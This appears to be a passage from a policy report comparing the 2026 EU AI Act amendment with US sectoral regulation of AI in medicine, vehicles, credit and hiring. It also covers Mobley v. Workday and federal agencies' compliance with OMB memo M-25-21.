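The Parliament and Council dropped the link between the start dates and the readiness of standards, guidance or other support, and fixed them at the two latest possible dates. They said they wanted legal certainty and no further delays. They still told the Commission to have that support in place in time.

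Parliament adopted its amendments to the proposal on 26 March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal in May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and the Council did so on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for hiring tools.

The rules for Annex III uses will therefore start sixteen months late, and those for regulated products a year late. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, describes extensions of "up to two years". That is true only if counted from the Act's general start date in August 2026, since the rules for regulated products were not due until August 2027.

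### Longer grace periods and lighter duties

The delay also gives companies more time to sell products that may never have to comply. Lawfully selling one copy of a system before the start date exempts all later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If a vendor sells its first copy of a tool in November 2027, it can sell the same tool to new employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment.

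The August 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems was already in the 2024 Act, although some law-firm summaries present it as part of the 2026 deal.

Machinery manufacturers got the most far-reaching relief. An AI system that stops an industrial press when a hand comes too close would have had to meet the Act's requirements directly. The Commission must now instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If it does this fully and on time, the press operator should lose little protection. The manufacturer would have one main law to follow instead of two.

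Other product manufacturers may also get some relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already provides the same protection as a particular AI Act duty, so that it can limit the duplication without lowering the overall level of protection.

The amendment also narrowed the high-risk tier for products. It introduced a new definition of "safety component" and excluded AI in products that need outside assessment only because of issues such as radio interference.

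Small mid-caps, companies too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business but with fewer than 750 employees, may now use simplified technical documentation and benefit from the lower limit on fines. A hiring vendor of that size would have less documentation to write but would still have to look for bias and correct it.

### What lawmakers refused and what they added

The Commission had proposed larger cuts. It wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI (the "AI literacy" duty) and have governments encourage training instead. Parliament and the Council kept the duty in a softer form, though some law-firm summaries describe the Commission's proposal as the outcome.

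The Commission also proposed that providers claiming an exemption from the high-risk tier should no longer have to register their systems in the EU database. The European Parliament objected in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) that registration was crucial for supervision and public accountability. If a provider wrongly decides that its system is exempt, the database entry may be the only public sign of the mistake. The final law keeps the registration requirement and only shortens the form.

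Lawmakers were also stricter than the Commission about sensitive personal data. The Commission would have let companies use data such as ethnicity or health where "necessary" to find and correct bias. The final text allows this only where "strictly necessary".

Parliament also added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. It included the ban in its March amendments, citing the spread of "nudification" apps, and the final law extends it to child sexual abuse material.

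The EU's AI Office gained wider powers over the systems it supervises. If a large AI company sold a hiring tool based on its own model, officials could inspect its premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to explain how the tool works. If the company refused to cooperate, the AI Office could impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate, the office has four months to say whether it will.

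National bodies that enforce discrimination law now have a clearer way to get evidence. A German equality body investigating the CV-ranking tool can ask the market surveillance authority for the vendor's documentation, and the authority must obtain it from the vendor if necessary. The equality body can still ask the vendor directly if other laws give it that power.

### A repair or a retreat

The Parliament and Council say the amendment makes the Act workable without lowering protection. Industry generally wanted more time. Banks, whose credit-scoring systems are high-risk, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

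In November 2025, shortly before the Commission published its proposals, more than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions urged it to abandon the wider digital package that included the AI amendments. They called the package a historic rollback of digital rights.

Campaigners also object to the way the standards are made. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* describes a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, about how the Commission ensures that the work is open and accountable. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). It matters who writes the standards because a standard on bias, for example, will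 help decide how much unfairness a hiring tool may show.

Some critics think the amendment did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. On this view, the EU delayed the rules without fixing the underlying problem.

For hiring tools, the evidence mostly supports the view that the EU postponed its rules to repair them rather than abandon them. Vendors' main duties are almost unchanged, and lawmakers who wanted to abandon those duties probably would not have set a fixed date or given inspectors more power. Applicants still lose sixteen months of protection, and possibly more if the employer uses an older tool.

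The high-risk rules had to wait because the standards were late. But the late standards don't explain why the EU also gave machinery its own regime and larger companies simpler paperwork. Those changes came from a broader campaign to cut regulation and make European companies more competitive. The United States was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules, though the amending law doesn't mention this.

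### Whether the dates could move again

The first standard is a rough guide to how long the others will take. In late October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were about to open the consultation on the quality management standard, which took legal effect almost a year later. If the bias standard went out for consultation in September 2026 and moves at the same speed, it will take effect around September 2027. The vendor would then have about three months to test its tool against the standard before the rules start. That leaves little time for a failed vote or a disagreement with the Commission, and fairness is probably harder to agree on than quality management.

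The Commission has been drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards are late, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The guidelines would help companies decide what to do but would not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission could create one by adopting its own technical rules, called common specifications, but it would then have to solve the problems that have delayed the standards committee, and in less time.

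Moving the dates again would take another law. The 2026 amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the Commission would have to propose a new one by about the end of March 2027 if it took as long. But a bill that only changes a date can pass much faster. In 2025 the EU postponed some of its corporate sustainability reporting rules about seven weeks after the Commission proposed the delay. Lawmakers could therefore wait until the summer of 2027 to see whether the standards are ready.

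The rules for hiring tools could realistically be delayed a second time, because the argument for the first delay would apply again if the standards were missing. It still seems more likely that the rules will start in December 2027 with some standards unfinished. Lawmakers deliberately made the start date independent of the standards, and the Commission is preparing for a period when the rules apply before all the standards are ready.

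Further exceptions for particular products look more likely than another general delay. In December 2025, as part of a revision of the medical device laws, the Commission proposed treating medical devices much as the July amendment treats machinery. The amendment left them fully subject to the AI Act. If lawmakers accept the proposal, a program that reads hospital scans will no longer have to meet most of the Act's requirements directly, and its safeguards will depend on what the EU writes into medical device law. Lawmakers could not move hiring tools out of the Act in the same way, because the EU has no product safety law for recruitment software.

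## How US federal agencies apply existing law, sector by sector

Companies in the United States usually need a federal agency's permission to sell software that reads hospital scans. They don't need it to sell software that ranks job applicants or to add driver-assistance software to cars. Congress wrote most of the laws behind these differences before AI was a commercial product. The laws apply to AI because they regulate products and decisions that now involve it, such as medical devices, cars, lending and hiring.

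### Medicine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify by itself. As under the EU's AI Act, the maker's claims largely determine which rules apply.

Most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This often requires no new clinical trial. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, and the FDA assesses evidence about the device itself. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials showing that they are safe and effective.

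In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them, through the De Novo route. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it. Makers of similar programs could then claim equivalence to IDx-DR. By the end of 2024 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,000 entries.

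Software changes often, and a new FDA review for every significant update would be slow. Since December 2022, the law has let a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the maker will test them. For example, a maker might plan to retrain its program on images from a new type of scanner and release the update only if it finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images as the previous version. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another application.

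Some software that advises doctors is exempt from the FDA's device rules. Under a 2016 law, it is not a device if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, it works with ordinary medical information, it gives recommendations to a health professional, and it lets that professional independently check the basis for them. This could exempt a program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and patient details behind the suggestion, but not one that finds a tumour on a scan. The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026, when it said it would generally not enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation where only one option makes clinical sense.

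The boundary between software the FDA regulates as a medical device and software it doesn't has been a weak point. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis-prediction program from the records company Epic that had no FDA clearance. When Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. The following year, the FDA said that it regards software predicting such urgent conditions as a medical device.

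After a device is sold, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries, generally within 30 days, and the FDA can order a recall. Patients can usually sue under state law over devices cleared through the 510(k) route, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court blocked most such claims over devices with premarket approval. Patients injured by a device that passed this stricter review can therefore have fewer ways to get compensation.

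The FDA regulates products and leaves medical practice largely to the states. If a doctor asks a general-purpose chatbot about a rash, the doctor may be careless, but the chatbot's maker may fall outside the FDA's device rules if it never offered the product for diagnosis.

### Vehicles

Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and carmakers certify that each of their vehicles meets them. NHTSA tests some cars after they go on sale but does not approve models beforehand. Its standards include no general test of how well automated software drives, so a company does not have to show a federal official that its software can recognise a pedestrian at night.

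NHTSA deals with faulty vehicle software mainly through its power over safety defects, which covers code as well as physical parts. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. If the manufacturer denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

Applying existing law can take years. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in August 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update meant to keep drivers attentive. By April 2024 NHTSA had opened another investigation into whether the update worked.

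In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems so that it could learn of problems sooner. A 2025 revision gave them five days to report the most serious crashes. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise recalled 950 cars and later paid a $1.5 million penalty because its reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

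Federal law mostly covers the vehicle, while the states license drivers and decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. People injured in a crash can also sue the manufacturer under state law.

### Credit

Lenders don't need approval for a credit-scoring model either, but they must explain their refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age in any part of a credit transaction, whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules and supervises the largest banks, while other agencies supervise most of the rest.

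A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't say only that the applicant's score was too low. "Income too low for the amount requested" would be specific enough, if income was one of the main reasons.

With a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for income, debts and other factors, the lender can calculate its reasons for denying an applicant. Under the official commentary on the rules, it may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, and list the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons. In a machine-learning model the factors interact, so a large debt might matter only for applicants who recently changed jobs. Lenders then use statistical methods to estimate how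 much each factor contributed, and two reasonable methods can produce different lists of reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for denying credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes this duty, so it does not depend on the guidance, which the bureau can withdraw.

Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each, with a lower cap for class actions. The Act also covers business loans, which the EU's high-risk category does not. But it does not give applicants a right to have a person reconsider their application, and borrowers who accept a smaller or more expensive loan than they asked for may never receive reasons under it.

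### Employment

Federal law regulates hiring mainly through three anti-discrimination statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects disabled people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all three against private employers, except very small companies, which are exempt.

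None of these laws requires an employer to test a hiring tool before using it, tell applicants about it or explain a rejection. A person is entitled to reasons when a bank refuses her a car loan, but not when the bank's software rejects her for a job.

An applicant can sue over intentional discrimination, such as an employer instructing its software to reject women, or over disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Disparate impact matters more for AI because a program can learn a bias that nobody intended.

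The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black candidates, and neither was significantly related to doing the work. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

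### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of how these laws apply to AI is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

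A software vendor can be liable under discrimination law as an employer's agent, because the statutes define "employer" to include agents. Judge Rita Lin ruled this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), after Workday argued that the law didn't cover it because it only supplied software. She reasoned that Workday could be liable if employers had handed it their traditional task of deciding whom to reject or advance. A spreadsheet maker would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

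Judge Lin worried that exempting vendors would leave a gap in the law. If a vendor secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, an employer that didn't know about the design could not have intended to discriminate, so with the vendor exempt, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She still dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its software to discriminate. His disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability continued.

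The age claim has faced the most difficulty. Federal appeals courts covering parts of the Midwest and the South have held that the age discrimination act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin ruled on 6 March 2026 that applicants can sue too, according to HR Dive (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), but the company could still raise the issue after a final judgment.

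In June she also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants living elsewhere. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the plaintiffs had linked the case to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. The ruling also let another plaintiff argue that the software had treated gaps for medical leave as a sign of illness. Workday denies the claims. It told HR Dive that its tools look only at job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

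In May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let applicants over 40 join a collective age discrimination claim over Workday's system. One of the tools at issue compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin concluded in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question they all share, even if employers gave its results different weight.

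More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and to reject separate class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the vast majority of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on a disputed feature as from 112 that had. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

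The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because applicants are often rejected or ignored everywhere, and a biased tool would change how often that happened to older people. Workday's more serious objections are that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove that the software caused age discrimination.

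Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The 2024 ruling on vendors still gives companies that sell hiring software a reason to test their products. But judges elsewhere do not have to follow it, because it is a trial court's decision.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case and published guidance on testing hiring software for disparate impact. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

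In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules. In December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the legal argument for the retreat. The office, which advises the rest of the government on the law, argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to even them out, and that the Constitution forbids the government from pressuring them to do so.

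The opinion cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who would have been promoted. Defenders of disparate impact can point out that the Court left the doctrine in place and ruled against New Haven because the city had too little evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

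The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection methods such as aptitude tests are related to the job. An employer would only have to show that its method rationally serves a valid business purpose. The presumption is hard to reconcile with Title VII, which requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Almost any ranking tool would pass the office's test, since saving recruiters' time is a valid business purpose.

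The EEOC has since withdrawn more guidance. On 30 June it rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines explain how employers should check whether a test excludes one group more than another and how to show that it predicts performance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have completed the withdrawal by early December 2026.

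In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports don't show whom a hiring tool rejected, but investigators can use them to decide where to look, for example when an employer has unusually few women in one kind of job.

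### Why private plaintiffs can still sue

Neither an executive order nor a legal opinion can amend Title VII. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the June opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Courts can reject its reasoning, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive. An applicant must complain to the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can sue even if the agency disagrees.

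Some former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell. An employer that stops checking its hiring tools because the federal government has lost interest could still lose a private lawsuit, including one filed under a later president.

Credit applicants have a weaker legal basis for disparate-impact claims than job applicants. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. Borrowers have therefore relied heavily on the CFPB's rules. Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

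The federal retreat still makes private lawsuits harder. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, while a private applicant usually has to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before getting them. Judge Lin also gave some weight to the EEOC's long-held view that the age discrimination act protects applicants, and the agency could abandon that view. The greatest threat to private claims is that the Supreme Court might adopt the Justice Department's reasoning, which would then bind every court.

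### The CV-ranking tool under federal law

The American vendor needs no federal approval to sell its CV-ranking tool to the Colorado employer, but it can face federal action for claims it can't support. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, took action against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. The vendor takes the same risk if it calls its CV tool "bias-free," and can avoid that risk by not making the claim.

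Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for similar jobs, and the tool shortlists 180 men and 80 women. The selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women, so the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. This is a rule of thumb, and courts also consider whether chance could easily explain the gap.

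A woman the tool ranks low gets a standard rejection email. Federal law gives her no right to know that software ranked her or how other women fared. If she suspects bias anyway, she has 300 days to complain to the EEOC, or 180 in states without a suitable agency. If her complaint alleges only disparate impact, the EEOC will probably close it and send her a letter giving her 90 days to sue.

In court, her lawyers must identify the ranking as the practice that caused the gap. They need enough facts to make the claim plausible before they can obtain the applicant data that would prove it. The employer must then show that the ranking is job-related and consistent with business necessity, perhaps with evidence that high scorers perform better once hired. Even if the employer succeeds, she can win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact, such as a version of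 the tool that ignores career breaks.

She could sue the employer and, if the Colorado court accepts Judge Lin's reasoning, the vendor. If she won a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, she could get lost wages, legal fees and an order to hire her. She couldn't get punitive damages or compensation for distress, which the statute allows only for intentional discrimination. If the job would have paid little more than the one she has, few lawyers would take her case unless other applicants joined it.

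The vendor also has to be careful about how it corrects the bias. Since 1991 Title VII has prohibited adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so adding five points to every woman's score would probably be illegal. Dropping a variable unrelated to the job, such as membership of a women's football club, has usually been safer. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and cites a court decision that extended similar reasoning to sex. A vendor that corrects its tool to comply with EU law could therefore face the argument in the United States that the correction was discriminatory. No court appears to have applied this argument to such a correction. Removing an unfair obstacle is also easier to defend than aiming for a fixed share of women.

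### The case for and against sectoral law

FDA reviewers can judge whether a trial of 900 patients supports a diagnostic claim, while a general AI authority would have to hire people who could. Sectoral regulators also have powers they can use on software, as the Tesla recall showed. US credit rules required lenders to give reasons for denying credit long before machine learning, and still do, whereas the EU's high-risk rules for credit scoring won't apply until December 2027.

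Title VII covers hiring discrimination by a human recruiter as well as by a CV-ranking program, while the AI Act covers only the program. Bowen and Lölfing suggest that companies in health care and finance with little EU business can reasonably build their compliance around American rules, because those sectors are already heavily regulated.

The drawback is that protection depends on which statute covers a use. In the 1970s Congress gave borrowers a right to know why they were denied credit, but it has never given job applicants a similar right to know why they were rejected. A tool can also escape review because of a definition, as the sepsis program did. A horizontal law would give legislators one place to close such gaps, though it would not remove all of them.

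Enforcement can also change faster than the law. Between 2024 and 2026 the EEOC went from supporting Mobley's lawsuit to trying to withdraw the guidelines that employers use to check their tools, though Title VII did not change. A vendor designing a product to last five years can't assume that the current administration's priorities will last as long, and job applicants can't count on the EEOC to investigate. The FDA's review of medical devices has been steadier because Congress required it by statute, although the agency can still adjust the boundaries of what it reviews.

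### How wide the gap with the EU is

The United States and the EU regulate software that reads medical scans in similar ways. In the United States, a maker needs clearance from the FDA, a government agency. In the EU, it usually needs a certificate from an outside assessor, which is in most cases a private company that the manufacturer pays. Both American law and the EU's AI Act let a provider plan certain changes in advance and make them without repeating the assessment. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have also incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard that device makers commonly follow in Europe.

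US and EU rules differ much more for software that only advises doctors. EU device law generally covers software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment, even if the doctor can check its reasoning. A program that recommends drugs could therefore need an outside assessment in Germany but no review in the United States.

For hiring tools, US federal law has no equivalent of the duties the EU places on vendors for data, documentation and human oversight. The two systems differ less on who checks a tool, because neither requires an official to examine it before sale.

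Among the four sectors, vehicles have the widest gap between US and EU requirements for outside approval before sale. A carmaker needs a national authority's approval to sell a new model in the EU, but certifies the model itself in the United States. The comparison is mixed for credit, where American lenders already have to give specific reasons for a refusal but won't have to meet anything like the EU's testing and documentation requirements.

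| Use | US federal rule before sale or use | US federal law after harm | EU rule for the same use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads medical scans | FDA review, usually for equivalence to an existing device | Injury reports, recalls, some state-law claims | Outside assessment under device law; AI Act requirements from August 2028 |
| Automated driving software | Manufacturer certifies the vehicle | Crash reports, defect investigations, recalls | Approval by a national authority; AI requirements to come through vehicle law |
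| Scoring a person for a loan | No approval of the model | Reasons for refusal, regulators' enforcement, private lawsuits | Provider's self-assessment and lender's impact assessment from December 2027 |
| Ranking job applicants | No approval, notice or required testing | EEOC complaint and private lawsuits; little federal enforcement of disparate impact | Provider's self-assessment and employer's notice to applicants from December 2027 |

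## Voluntary frameworks and rules for the US government's own AI

No federal law requires the vendor to test its CV-ranking tool for bias before selling it, but the government has published detailed advice on how to do so. The government's own use of AI is subject to binding rules. Since April 2026, most federal agencies have had to test and monitor the AI behind their most important decisions, which can include hiring.

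### The NIST framework

NIST's voluntary risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, might give one manager the authority to stop a release that fails a bias test. Mapping means working out where a system will be used and whom it could harm. The vendor might record at the design stage that the tool could mark down applicants with career breaks. To measure that risk, it could compare the shortlisting rates of men and women. Managing means acting on the results, for example by removing the career-break variable and testing the tool again.

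*NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) lists 72 items under these functions, but NIST sets no pass marks. It wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and leaves each to decide how much risk to accept. A vendor could find that its tool shortlists women at two-thirds of the rate for men, judge this acceptable, and still truthfully say that it had used the framework. NIST does not certify users, and the vendor would not have to publish its results.

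NIST added guidance on generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency outlined separate guidance for critical infrastructure in April 2026 but does not appear to have finished the revision by early December. The revised version may still recommend that hiring vendors look for harmful bias, because managing it is one of the framework's stated aims and the White House's instruction did not mention bias.

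### The company commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already available, so they did not apply to an ordinary CV-ranking tool.

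*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no tests drawn from the promises, using public evidence of what each had done by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

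These scores measure what companies disclosed as well as what they did. A company that guarded its model weights carefully but said nothing about it could score zero. Some companies received full scores for marking AI-generated content only because they made no sound or image models.

Wang and colleagues point out that nobody formally withdrew the AI companies' voluntary commitments when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. But the White House had never set up a way to monitor them, and the companies had promised to follow them only until regulation covered the same issues. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the government's voluntary arrangements with AI companies now centre on access to new models before release, and that many of the details are confidential.

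### Binding rules for federal agencies

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memo M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. The memo does not regulate private companies or cover national security systems, and its rules on risky uses exempt the intelligence agencies.

*Memo 25-21*, as reproduced in the AGORA database, defines an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, including their access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. OMB also listed 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including screening job applicants, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. An agency that thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must document its reasons.

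For high-impact AI, agencies must:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely impact, and have someone in the agency who did not develop it review the assessment
- monitor it for errors and harm
- train the staff who operate it
- keep it under human oversight
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate

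Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement if it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

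M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memo whose similar requirements had applied since December 2024. The Trump administration merged the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains, and kept many of the safeguards, but dropped the requirement to notify people when AI led to a decision against them. A rejected applicant may therefore have a right to human review of an AI-assisted decision without knowing that AI was involved.

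### What agencies did by the deadline

Compliance was uneven, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review breast exams. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

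Other agencies reclassified their AI uses. The Department of Energy, for example, changed both of its deployed high-impact uses to not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Few agencies used waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for a system that it did not consider high-impact. A waiver requires an annual review and a report to OMB, so agencies have little reason to request one if they can decide that the rules don't apply.

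FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its updated inventory in July, more than three months late. In January, DHS had classified ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers find leads, as not high-impact. The department argued that the tool only supplies addresses, which are not a principal basis for any decision.

In September the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA had reported none, although it was testing a system to flag possible fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered that system high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed. The inspector general has the better argument, since a fraud flag can affect a borrower long before anyone proves fraud.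 The SBA has accepted the recommendation to improve how it identifies such uses.

### The CV-ranking tool in a federal office

If a federal agency bought the CV-ranking tool, M-25-21 would presume it to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that they can often overcome this presumption. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) states that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches their own conclusion. OPM applies this reasoning to résumé screening, and also to ranking if an official reviews and certifies the results and other conditions are met.

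Kupor, OPM's director, adds that if officials simply approve what the software produces, the agency must treat the software as high-impact. This limits the exemption in principle, but it is difficult to apply when the software ranks applicants. An official with 900 applications who reads them all gains little from the ranking, and one who reads only the top 20 has rejected the other 880 because of it.

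Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). OPM believes that agencies have been too cautious and that hiring takes too long. In the EU, software that ranks applicants is not exempt just because a recruiter approves the results.

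### How the federal list compares with Annex III

The American and EU lists of risky uses overlap a good deal, although they apply to different organisations.

| Use | M-25-21 | Annex III of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
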